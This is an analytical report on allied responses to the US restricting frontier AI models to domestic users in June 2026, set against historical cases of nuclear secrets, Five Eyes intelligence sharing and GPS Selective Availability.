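# How allies react when frontier AI models are released at home first

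## What domestic-first release means and how an ally can respond

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two newest AI models from Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The controls lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

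In a domestic-first release, users in an AI developer's home country get a model earlier than others, get a stronger version, or are the only ones to get it. Governments have long favoured their own people in similar ways with some other technologies. Hardly any frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, come from outside the United States and China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind such models at about 90 per cent. An American ally, meaning a country with a mutual-defence pact or an intelligence-sharing agreement with the United States, is therefore usually a customer for these models and can lose access to them.

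### Forms of domestic priority

The mildest form of domestic-first release is a head start for domestic firms. On 26 June 2026 a second American developer released its next generation of models only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. The law firm Mayer Brown reported in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the developer expected a broader release within weeks. If such a group sits mostly in the United States, allied firms wait while their American competitors learn to use the new system. A few weeks' delay will hardly affect a publisher, but it might harm a bank trying to patch its software before attackers find the holes.

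A developer can also keep a stronger version at home. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, but Fable 5 has heavier safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and block those that look like hacking, along with many harmless ones. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners for defensive security work. After the government approved it on 26 June, a set of American organisations got Mythos 5 back. Anthropic's international partners were still waiting on 30 June, so an American power company could have Mythos 5 while a Danish one had only Fable 5.

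On paper, the order of 12 June amounted to exclusive access. American citizens and permanent residents could go on using both models, and nobody else could without a licence. But Anthropic could not separate these users from the rest, so in practice nobody had the models. This probably helped to end the affair, because American customers had lost their tools too, and within days more than 170 technology executives had signed an open letter against the curbs. American customers would have had much less to complain about if they had kept their access.

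Governments can also use ranked lists to decide who gets access. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, put eighteen close allies in a top tier and countries under arms embargo at the bottom, and capped imports of computing power for everyone in between. The Commerce Department's letter of 26 June 2026 ranked organisations instead of countries. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how the letter lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the entities named in an annex and their foreign employees. A French engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the French state's own cyber-defenders could not unless they were also listed. An ally facing such a list can at least ask to be added or moved up.

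### Who decides

Companies also decide for themselves who gets access. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme, before any government order existed. But a company that excludes all foreign customers gives up revenue, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect growing sales outside the United States to make that unattractive. The government that orders a shutdown does not bear that loss, and in June its order prevailed.

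Much of what has happened since falls between company choice and government command. The developer that held back its models on 26 June did so at the government's request. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new releases, but by mid-October the administration had not published the resulting framework. One unknown listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) is whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

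An ally can fine a company, sue it, or write penalties into a contract. But in June the company was obeying US law, so business and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy, and only the US government could help them. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reported that the matter came up at the allies' July meeting in Ankara, but only in informal conversations.

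### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from the whole world at short notice because no customer had a copy of it. A trained model is, for practical purposes, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the design they fit into. When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on servers it controls. Users send prompts to a server, which computes replies from the weights and sends back only the replies. The developer can cut someone off by having the server refuse their requests. Firms that used Fable 5 through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platforms.

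Some developers instead release open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run without further contact with the developer. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer has no control over the model after that. Neither the developer nor its government can delete copies held abroad. American export rules also mostly don't apply to published software, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

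A country that holds a model's weights still depends on others. It needs specialised chips, which are largely American, and the developer may keep its next model closed. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which is about building fully open AI search agents, argues that an organisation relying on someone else's open weights still has important dependencies further up the supply chain. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, and machines to run them, because a government can also close a download site.

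Falling back on an open-weight model can also mean using a less capable one. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the leading closed models. One test used 41 recent flaws in the V8 software engine. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code they choose, while the most capable closed models averaged about twenty. In another test, taking full control of a simulated company network required 32 steps. The best American models completed an average of 28.5 of them, and Kimi K3 only 17. The testers had disabled the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less out of those models than the figures suggest. Even so, a cyber-defence agency that had to fall back on Kimi K3 would notice the difference, though an office that uses AI to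 translate documents might not.

### American export controls in brief

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a technology passes to foreign countries or foreign persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main system for civilian and dual-use technology, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Normally, an item needs a licence if it is on a published list and is going to certain destinations. The department can also send a company a confidential "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence, without making a general rule. The June order was one of these letters.

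Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A company needs a licence for it only if sending the same technology to that country would require one. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, from before 2013, gives the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain, whom the rule treats as British. The rule does not cover foreigners with a green card.

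The ordinary licensing system ranks countries and favours allies. If a technology can go to the UK without a licence, an American firm can also show it to a British citizen in the United States without one. The June letter dropped this ranking and required a licence for every foreign person. One of its two legal grounds was a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for applying such grounds worldwide.

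It is also unsettled whether using a hosted model counts as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software does not, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is sceptical that a prompt and a reply could release the model's technology, since the user never sees the weights or the code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's authority plausible and the facts unclear. A customer with employees in Canada has taken the question to court. Meanwhile, an ally cannot tell from the published rules which models it might lose access to next.

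### What an ally can do

The obvious response is to ask for a place on the list. Britain tried this at the G7 summit in Evian within a week of the order but failed, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that the British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this earned British users no exemption. A place on the list can also come with terms. The United Arab Emirates, a US partner rather than a treaty ally, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a closer AI partnership.

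An ally can hedge by keeping its American supplier while paying for an alternative in case the supply stops. This alternative is called sovereign AI, meaning computing, models and staff that a country can still use if a foreign supplier or government withdraws. Its cost varies enormously with the country's ambition. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic machines to run existing open-weight models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, an option they call "a floor, not parity". If the trend holds, a single training run for a large frontier model will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, excluding the data centre.

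Buying elsewhere is a bigger step, because the ally gives up the American product for at least some of its work. President Macron threatened to do this in Evian, saying that his side would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. Because there are few European models, buying elsewhere often means using Chinese open weights, and R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the June outage helped their developers. But China also has export controls, and could keep its companies' future models at home.

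Some of the American firms that sell AI also sell advertising, software and cloud storage in allied countries, and those countries can tax or regulate that business. The best-known measure is the digital services tax, which falls on large digital firms' revenue from a country's users. These taxes have been in dispute since 2018, so frontier AI cannot have prompted them.

Trade retaliation goes further and can hit goods that have nothing to do with AI. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument permits countermeasures when a foreign state uses trade pressure to force a change of policy. The June order fits the instrument badly because it came with no demands on Europe. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, warned against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at any allied country. An access list with conditions on an ally's tax or China policy would fit much better.

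Finally, an ally can do nothing. The order took effect faster than any procurement office could react, and it ended before most ministries could have drafted a tender. A government that expects the next outage to be as short may reasonably wait it out. Inaction is also the hardest response to detect, because governments rarely announce that they have renewed a contract as usual. Anyone who judges allied reactions from speeches and headlines will therefore tend to overstate them.

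### Trust, and what would have come anyway

Here, "trust" means the expectation that supply will continue. This is narrower than its use in speeches, and it can be checked against polls, contracts and budgets, though some of these are much better evidence than others.

Many polls don't measure whether people expect a service to keep working. Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) concerns privacy, and a person can worry about her data while being quite sure that the service will work tomorrow. Euronews' *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* (2026) is closer, but it covers what people want rather than what they expect. It also appeared only twelve days after the order, so some of the answers may well predate it.

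Contracts are better evidence of whether an ally still trusts its supplier. A ministry that has lost trust may sign for one year instead of five, add a second supplier, or insist on running the model on its own machines. But a ministry with no alternative will renew whether or not it trusts the supplier. Budgets are probably the best evidence, since money for duplicate capacity is mostly wasted if the original supply is safe, though governments also build data centres for jobs and prestige.

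The most important question is which responses follow from a loss of access and which would have come anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski see the scramble after June as what theory predicts, drawing on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed how states at the hub of a global network can cut others off from it. In Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, coercion encourages other states to leave the network, and repeated coercion speeds their exit. But some of the exit was already under way. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), worries about dependence on foreign closed models drove European backing for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. In September 2025, nine months before the order, Mistral reached a valuation of $14 billion when ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led a €1.7 billion funding round. A European AI budget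 announced in July 2026 therefore proves little by itself about the order's effect. It would be stronger evidence if the sum were larger than the government had planned in May, or if officials had turned down the same project a year earlier.

June 2026 is also hard to learn from, because everyone lost access to the models at once, leaving no unaffected ally for comparison. The 2025 framework did sort allies into tiers, and some in the middle tier protested, but the Trump administration rescinded it before its main obligations took effect. The disputes over nuclear secrets, satellite navigation and encryption are older, and enough years have passed to see what the allies spent money on.

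## Nuclear and intelligence secrets: how the United States has ranked its allies since 1946

The nuclear dispute began with a joint project. Britain started its own atomic bomb programme, codenamed Tube Alloys, during the Second World War, and Churchill and Roosevelt merged it with the Manhattan Project at the Quebec Conference in August 1943. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, and Canada also took part. In September 1944 the two leaders signed a note promising full collaboration after the war, so British ministers had good reason to expect it.

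Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The Act put American nuclear work under a civilian commission and forbade the commission to share weapons secrets with any foreign country. The Senate approved the bill unanimously and the House by 265 votes to 79, and President Truman signed it on 1 August. Hardly any of the members who voted knew of the wartime promises, which both governments had kept secret. Like the order of June 2026, the Act treated close allies the same as every other foreign country.

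### The British bomb and the return of sharing

In January 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, and a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British atomic bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had told colleagues after an unpleasant talk with his American counterpart that Britain needed one with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and became the third nuclear power. The government hoped that this would impress Washington enough to resume the exchange of nuclear information. But in November the United States tested a true hydrogen bomb, and Britain was again several years behind.

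Britain was also slow to produce atomic bombs. It had ten in 1955 and fourteen in 1956, too few for the Royal Air Force, so the United States agreed to supply American ones under an arrangement called Project E. American personnel kept custody of these weapons in peacetime. The RAF could use the bombs without learning how to make them, and the United States could withhold them, so the RAF was roughly in the position of a customer who uses a hosted AI model.

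The Cabinet had agreed in July 1954 to develop a hydrogen bomb. In October 1957, three weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower promised the new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to change the law. A British thermonuclear design worked in a test that November. Congress amended the Act the following summer, and on 3 July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which lets them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. Macmillan called it "the Great Prize". Britain carried out 24 nuclear tests in Nevada between 1962 and 1991.

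Exclusion probably did not cause the British programme, since ministers had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, eight months before the Act. They wanted a bomb because they thought a great power should have one, and they would probably have wanted it even with American help. Canada's case is stronger evidence, because the Act shut it out too, after it had contributed to the same wartime project, and it built no bomb. France had no comparable wartime partnership to lose, and it tested a bomb in 1960. The Act probably did make the British programme more expensive, because Britain had to build a chain of plants and laboratories that it might otherwise have shared with the Americans, and rediscover things that some of its own scientists had seen at Los Alamos.

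The case that Britain's programme won back access is stronger, though not as strong as British politicians liked to think. The atomic test of 1952 did not reopen the exchange. Eisenhower made his promise before the successful test of November 1957, and the shock of Sputnik seems to have moved him more than anything the British had done that month. But when Congress changed the law, it allowed the fullest sharing only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons, and Britain was the only ally that met this condition. Britain therefore needed its programme to regain access, but it succeeded only after twelve years and a change in the Soviet threat.

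### How Five Eyes sharing works

On 5 March 1946, five months before Truman signed the McMahon Act, British and American codebreakers signed the UKUSA agreement, which had the opposite effect. It continued their wartime work together on signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications). Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* quotes its central pledge, that each side would give the other its communications intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine". The exchange covered every stage, from collecting messages and obtaining code equipment to breaking the codes and translating the results. The two sides also agreed to tell no third party that the pact existed.

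In 1946 the United States shared nearly all its signals intelligence with Britain but none of its nuclear secrets. Congress saw nuclear knowledge as complete and as belonging to the United States. Both countries had to keep producing signals intelligence every day, and Britain had stations in places where the United States had none. If Washington had cut Britain off, it would have lost intelligence at once.

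The agreement later took in three more countries, forming the group now called the Five Eyes. *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), a release from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, dates Canada's entry to 1948 and Australia's and New Zealand's to 1956. In American usage the other four members are "second parties". NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* traces these ties to separate wartime relationships that the US Army and Navy had built with Britain and the Dominions. "Third parties" are countries, including Germany, that receive selected material under their own narrower arrangements with the NSA. The five members have promised not to spy on one another, but the promise does not cover third parties. Germans learned this in 2013 from reports that the NSA had targeted their chancellor's phone.

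Some third parties also belong to wider groups. The "Nine Eyes" are the Five Eyes plus Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the "Fourteen Eyes" add Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* describes a network that reaches dozens of countries but is only as strong as its members' commitment.

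The inner group has its own ranking. *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (Filer 2019) recounts that New Zealand dealt with American signals agencies through Australia and Britain for three decades. The US Director of Central Intelligence did not approve direct relations between the NSA and its New Zealand counterpart, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), until 1980.

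The American agency that writes a report decides which countries may read it, even among members, and marks it accordingly. NOFORN means that no foreign national may see it, and REL TO, followed by a list of countries, means that those countries may. A 2008 NSA presentation on XKeyscore, a system for searching intercepted internet traffic, was marked REL TO USA, AUS, CAN, GBR, NZL, which opened it to all five members.

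The clearest recent example of NOFORN concerns Ukraine. In August 2025 CBS reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had applied the marking to everything about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks in a directive dated 20 July. Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025) reported that agencies could share only public information, though military intelligence for Ukraine's defence was exempt. CBS relied on unnamed intelligence officials, and Gabbard's office denied the story, as RNZ's *Spy agencies quiet on reported US blocking of Five Eyes intel sharing* (2025) noted. New Zealand's agencies would not say whether they had lost access to any intelligence.

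The AI restrictions of 2025 and 2026 follow both patterns. The order of 12 June amounted to NOFORN for a commercial product. The AI Diffusion Rule's list of eighteen favoured allies looked more like REL TO, as did the annex that reopened Mythos 5 to named organisations two weeks after the order. The difference matters a good deal to an ally, because the United States can add or remove a single name from a list.

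### New Zealand after 1985

New Zealand's Labour government, elected in 1984 under David Lange, had promised to keep out ships that ran on nuclear power or might carry nuclear weapons. In February 1985 it refused entry to the USS *Buchanan*, an ageing destroyer, because the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny what was on board. Within days, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to NZ*, Washington cut its "visible" intelligence and military ties with New Zealand. Time's *A Rise in the Temperature* reported Lange's account of the cuts so far, which included joint exercises, training and some intelligence sharing. The United States also withdrew its defence guarantee under ANZUS, the 1951 treaty between the two countries and Australia. It acted partly to deter others, because it worried that more important allies, above all Japan, might copy the ban, according to the national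 encyclopaedia Te Ara.

How much intelligence New Zealand lost is still in dispute. Filer cites an account in which the NSA asked the other members to strip American content from what they sent to Wellington, and the GCSB lost its seat at a regional signals conference. Battersby and Ball (2023), in *The Phantom Eye*, found that the published histories contradict one another. In one, American intelligence "virtually ceased". In another, New Zealand was "mostly, but not entirely" expelled until 2006. A third reports a new category of "four eyes only" material and separate briefings for New Zealand's liaison officers in Australia. One author claims that New Zealand was the side that stopped sharing. Battersby and Ball could not resolve these differences, because the GCSB has released almost none of its records.

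Te Ara's *Nuclear-free New Zealand* confirms that the GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, kept working within the Five Eyes network after Washington suspended security cooperation. Filer cites the bureau's own count for 1985–86, when one station intercepted 165,174 messages from targets including the Soviet Union, Japan and the United Nations, and the bureau continued to share its interceptions with its allies. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in July 1985, five months into the suspension, the GCSB could still ask the NSA and Britain's GCHQ to monitor certain Paris telephone addresses, and it did.

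The intelligence agencies softened the American ban on sharing intelligence with New Zealand. Powerful people in Washington wanted a complete break, but the NSA's director, Lincoln Faurer, argued against it. One historian whom Battersby and Ball cite found that British and Australian agencies did their best to get around the ban by sending New Zealand their own intelligence, and that even the NSA quietly helped to get around it. The GCSB's director wrote in 1986 of "official cautiousness and private cordiality". Battersby and Ball think the group survives such quarrels because it is an arrangement between agencies that are used to working together, whatever their governments' policies.

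New Zealand also increased its own intelligence spending. The government raised the GCSB's budget, which allowed it to hire more staff, and in 1987 approved a $40 million satellite interception station at Waihopai. Lange presented this as New Zealand becoming self-reliant in intelligence, and Filer attributes it partly to the dispute. But the GCSB had first considered satellite interception in 1979, and the investigative journalist Nicky Hager maintains that officials always meant to connect Waihopai to the Five Eyes network. He dates the station's entry into the network's global interception system to 1994. According to another account, the NSA paid for the station. The spending gave New Zealand more to offer its partners but did not make it independent of them. The GCSB itself had concluded that it could not handle the workload if all American help with collection stopped.

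Full intelligence sharing between the United States and New Zealand resumed in 2006. Military cooperation resumed on a separate schedule. The United States let New Zealand into a joint exercise off Singapore in August 2005, after what AFP (2005) called a 20-year freeze with exceptions such as Afghanistan. The two governments signed the Wellington Declaration in 2010, and two years later the Pentagon lifted its ban on New Zealand warships at American bases, according to the diplomatic oral-history archive ADST.

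The exclusion failed to change New Zealand's policy, since the country never repealed the nuclear ban that Parliament had put into law in 1987. It may have deterred other allies, since Japan did not follow New Zealand, but Japan had many other reasons to avoid a fight with Washington. Battersby and Ball attribute New Zealand's return to realigned interests and to the reach its stations had gained in the meantime.

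### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

The sharpest cut of 2025 hit Ukraine, which has no defence pact with the United States. In early March, days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued on camera at the White House, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed the pause on television on 5 March, and the United States ended it on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. During the pause, the US government also suspended Ukrainian accounts on its portal for commercial satellite images. Maxar, an American company whose images were on the portal, said publicly that the government had made that decision. An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia (2025) claimed that the freeze also cut Britain and Australia off from updates on Russian troop movements. Ratcliffe did not confirm this, and the claim needs better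 support than an opinion piece.

The pause lasted about a week. Its effect on allies is hard to isolate because they were already arguing about American reliability, but it showed them that Washington would cut intelligence sharing to get a concession from a friendly government at war. The pause was closer to coercion than anything in the June 2026 order.

Later in 2025 the Dutch services began withholding some intelligence from the United States. In April they were still sharing as before, despite the worries of former officials. DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025) quotes a source who called cooperation essential in some matters. By October the heads of both services were telling the newspaper de Volkskrant that this had changed. The military intelligence chief, Peter Reesink, said they sometimes no longer told the Americans things. His civilian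 counterpart, Erik Akerboom, said they now decided case by case and were alert to the politicisation of intelligence and to human rights violations. DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) adds that the two men could not rule out that raw data on Dutch citizens was still reaching the United States.

This is the best evidence of lost trust in the episode because named officials described their own conduct, but it is modest. The chiefs called overall relations excellent, according to Odessa Journal. They also reported closer intelligence sharing, including of raw data, among a group of European services that includes Britain, Germany, France and Poland, but Akerboom attributed this to Russia's war in Ukraine.

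The British case rests on weaker evidence. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because the US military had begun sinking such boats, which British officials thought was illegal. According to Bertrand's *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (2025), the pause had begun more than a month earlier, and Canada had told Washington that it did not want its intelligence used to target the strikes. All of this came from unnamed sources. The British government followed its policy of not commenting and called the United States its closest ally in security and intelligence (Washington Examiner, *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes*, 2025). Downing Street did not deny the report, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean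 strikes*. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democratic members of the House intelligence committee, wrote to Gabbard about the British, Dutch and Colombian reports, with the qualifier "if true".

The Dutch objected to the direction of American politics, and the British, if CNN's sources were right, to a particular military campaign. Neither was responding to an American refusal to share, so the two cases can't show that allies retaliate in kind when Washington withholds something. They do show that an ally can withhold some of what Washington wants without causing a break in relations.

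In January 2026, while Trump was pressing Denmark to give up Greenland, RBC-Ukraine relayed accounts from unnamed sources that European allies were limiting what they shared. In September, the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) described allies reassessing their needs and a trend towards greater autonomy. An article in Just Security, however, finds no collapse, since European services still depend heavily on American collection, but says partners now treat American reliability as "managed, not assumed".

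Some of the disruption had little to do with allies. The Reuters article *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reported that sharing with Congress and between American agencies had also slowed, partly because of a feud between Gabbard's office and the CIA. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, but officials told Reuters that problems persisted. A foreign service that received fewer reports in those months could easily have mistaken the effects of an internal American dispute for a decision about its own country.

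### How far the comparison with AI holds

Allies have usually had something to trade in intelligence. Byman (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, considers the information that the United States gets from its partners, at fairly low cost, vital to American security. That is why the NSA defended New Zealand in 1985 and why a Dutch decision to hold back intelligence is news. Most allies have no frontier model to offer in return for an American one, but they might bargain with other things. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-making machines, and Britain has offered its skill in testing models, though the UK AI Security Institute still lost access later in 2026.

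Britain regained access to American nuclear secrets without matching the American arsenal. It had to show enough progress that sharing saved both sides work. An ally with a good second-rank model might hope for similar terms, which would be cheaper than trying to match the best American models. But a bomb from 1952 could still deter an enemy in 1960, whereas a model loses much of its value within a year or two, so the ally would have to keep spending to remain a useful partner.

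Allies also softened intelligence cuts. A British officer who thought the treatment of New Zealand silly could send it a report of his own, but a British company with access to a hosted American model can't pass it on to a New Zealand firm in the same way. Ukraine's loss of satellite pictures in March 2025 is a closer precedent for restricting AI models, because there too a government shut foreign users out of an American company's product.

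When Washington cut the intelligence it shared with New Zealand, the loss fell on a small number of officials who were forbidden to talk about it, and scholars still disagree about how large the cut was. That secrecy let the agencies repair the damage quietly and spared politicians on both sides from having to answer for it. More people noticed when Anthropic switched off Fable 5, because banks, software firms and ministries across the allied countries were using it that day.

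## GPS Selective Availability and the birth of Galileo, 1983 to 2020

The Global Positioning System (GPS) lets anyone with a receiver work out their position from satellites that the US military runs. Between 1990 and 2000 the military deliberately made the public signal worse than its own. European governments approved the main development money for Galileo, the European Union's rival system, in March 2002, almost two years after the degradation had ended. Writers nonetheless often describe Galileo as Europe's answer to the degraded signal, which would make it the best-known case of allies paying for a substitute because Washington kept the better version for itself.

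### How Selective Availability worked

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet military sites, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once it was operational. The 1973 memo that set up the programme had already told its designers to consider civilian users, and the Pentagon had announced a policy of civilian access in 1981. Many histories still date civilian access from the 1983 announcement, but Weeden (2025), a former US Air Force officer who studies space policy, found no written order behind it. The announcement made the offer widely known, and American officials kept citing it in later arguments about civilian use.

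A GPS satellite continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get the distance. It needs distances to three satellites to fix its position, and a fourth to work out the error in its own clock. Errors in the satellites' data cause errors in the calculated position. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a satellite clock that is wrong by 100 billionths of a second makes the satellite seem 30 metres too near or too far.

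Selective Availability (SA) deliberately introduced errors into GPS positions. According to *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a US government briefing paper from 2000, the military varied the satellites' clock signals, which engineers call dithering, and altered the orbital data that the satellites broadcast. Both changes followed a code, so authorised receivers could reverse them. Other receivers gave horizontal positions within about 100 metres of the truth 95 per cent of the time, and the error varied in a way that kept users from quickly averaging it out. *The Galileo satellite system and its security implications* (Lindström and Gasparini, 2003) puts the worst errors at 2 kilometres and the accuracy of the civilian signal without SA at around ten metres.

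The military also had a separate encrypted signal, accurate to 6 metres or better. Allied armed forces could get receivers for it, but the Pentagon judged each foreign request and tightly controlled exports of the receivers. An allied air force could therefore have the more accurate signal while its country's airlines and surveyors had the degraded one, as American civilians did.

### Ways round the error

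Civilians could remove most of the Selective Availability error with a method called differential GPS. A station at a surveyed point compares its measured distance to each satellite with the true distance. If the true distance to one satellite is 21,000,000 metres and the station measures 21,000,060, it broadcasts a correction of minus 60 metres for that satellite, and a ship in the area subtracts 60 metres from its own measurement. This works because a wrong satellite clock affects the station and the ship equally, and wrong orbital data affects them almost equally, since the ship may be 100 kilometres from the station but the satellite is more than 20,000 kilometres from both.

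These corrections cut the error from about 100 metres to between 1 and 7. GAO's *Global Positioning Technology* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the price of a base station at between $10,000 and $200,000, which a port authority could afford. The US Coast Guard planned a chain of 50 stations, and the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives the accuracy as 1.5 metres at best, up to 460 kilometres from a station. A ship near the American coast could therefore get a more accurate position than a warship that relied on the encrypted signal alone. The SA error still changed so fast that the corrections took up most of the capacity of the Coast Guard's radio beacons, according to the National Academies report.

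The Department of Transportation went further and set up a system that would broadcast GPS corrections from satellites over the whole United States. Weeden notes that one federal agency was now paying to undo another's work. The Pentagon considered this system, and similar ones in Europe, a threat to national security.

The military had already had to turn SA off for the sake of its own troops. It activated SA on 25 March 1990 and set it to zero that September, a month after Iraq invaded Kuwait. According to the National Academies, the Pentagon bought more than 10,000 receivers from commercial manufacturers during the Gulf War. The most common model, described in the U.S. Army's *GPS Goes to War*, read only the civilian signal, so with SA on, American soldiers would also have had the 100-metre error. The military turned SA back on on 1 July 1991, after the fighting had ended.

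### From degradation to regional denial

By the mid-1990s some American analysts saw SA as a commercial liability. Pace, Frost and colleagues warned in *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a RAND Corporation study, that the United States would lose economic and diplomatic benefits if it became "an unreliable steward" of GPS. Congress voted to ban SA from May 1996 unless the Pentagon submitted a plan for denying GPS to enemies by other means. In March 1996 President Clinton issued the first national GPS policy, which promised a free civilian signal worldwide and stated the intention to end SA "within a decade".

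The policy also had a strategic purpose. In Weeden's account, American officials hoped that a good free signal would remove other countries' reasons for building their own systems, leaving everyone reliant on one that the US military controlled. Declassified papers in the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) support this. On 28 April 2000 Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, and his science adviser, Neal Lane, sent him a secret memo recommending that he end SA at once. The defence secretary had concluded that SA had "minimal military utility", and the Pentagon could now block GPS over a single region instead. Berger and Lane added that the decision might influence the Europeans, who were still deciding whether to build Galileo, and wrote that "we hope to discourage Galileo's development".

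Clinton announced the decision to turn off Selective Availability (SA) on 1 May 2000, and the error disappeared that night. His talking points included an assurance that the United States did not intend ever to use SA on the civilian signal again. But three days earlier, Clinton had signed an order telling the Pentagon to do nothing that would prevent reactivation. Berger and Lane explained that SA would be costly to remove and might be useful against a sudden, unexpected threat. In an earlier draft, their staff had wanted to keep it for use whenever "national interests" were under threat.

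The US government kept its assurance and left Selective Availability off even after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In September 2007 President George W. Bush agreed to stop buying satellites that had the feature (White House, *Statement by the Press Secretary*, 2007), and the next generation, GPS III, cannot apply it. According to the official American page *Selective Availability*, ending Selective Availability permanently was meant to remove a source of uncertainty that had worried civilian users worldwide, although the feature had been off for seven years.

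### Europe's reasons for Galileo

European interest in satellite navigation goes back to the 1980s. According to Weeden, Europeans explored both an international system and a share in GPS, and the United States blocked both. In 1998 the European transport commissioner, Neil Kinnock, still hoped for a joint project. CORDIS's *Commission outlines strategy for European role in GNSS development* quotes him: "We would greatly prefer to cooperate, but only under the right conditions." The main condition was that Europe take a full part in developing the system.

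American and European officials met three times that year. The Americans refused joint ownership or shared control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. But they said that if Europe accepted the GPS signal as the world standard, they would consider giving it a part in modernising the system and running the civilian side. They would also consider promising free access, an agreed notice period before any withdrawal of the signal, and an end to SA.

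In February 1999 the European Commission rejected reliance on GPS and proposed a separate system. The Commission's *Galileo* (1999) opens with three problems. First, Europe would have no control over a system on which the safety of its transport depended, and the existing signals were not good enough for all civilian needs. Second, the owner of a near-monopoly could start charging, and it might be impossible to develop an alternative quickly. Third, European firms would be at a disadvantage in a market the Commission expected to reach €40 billion by 2005. The Commission estimated that building the system would support 20,000 jobs and cost €2.2 to €2.9 billion.

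SA is not one of the three problems, though the complaint about performance may cover it. The Commission already had a cheaper remedy for poor accuracy in EGNOS, which Europe had been working on since the mid-1990s. EGNOS uses three satellites and a network of ground stations to check and correct GPS signals. It would have been enough if the 100-metre error had been the only problem.

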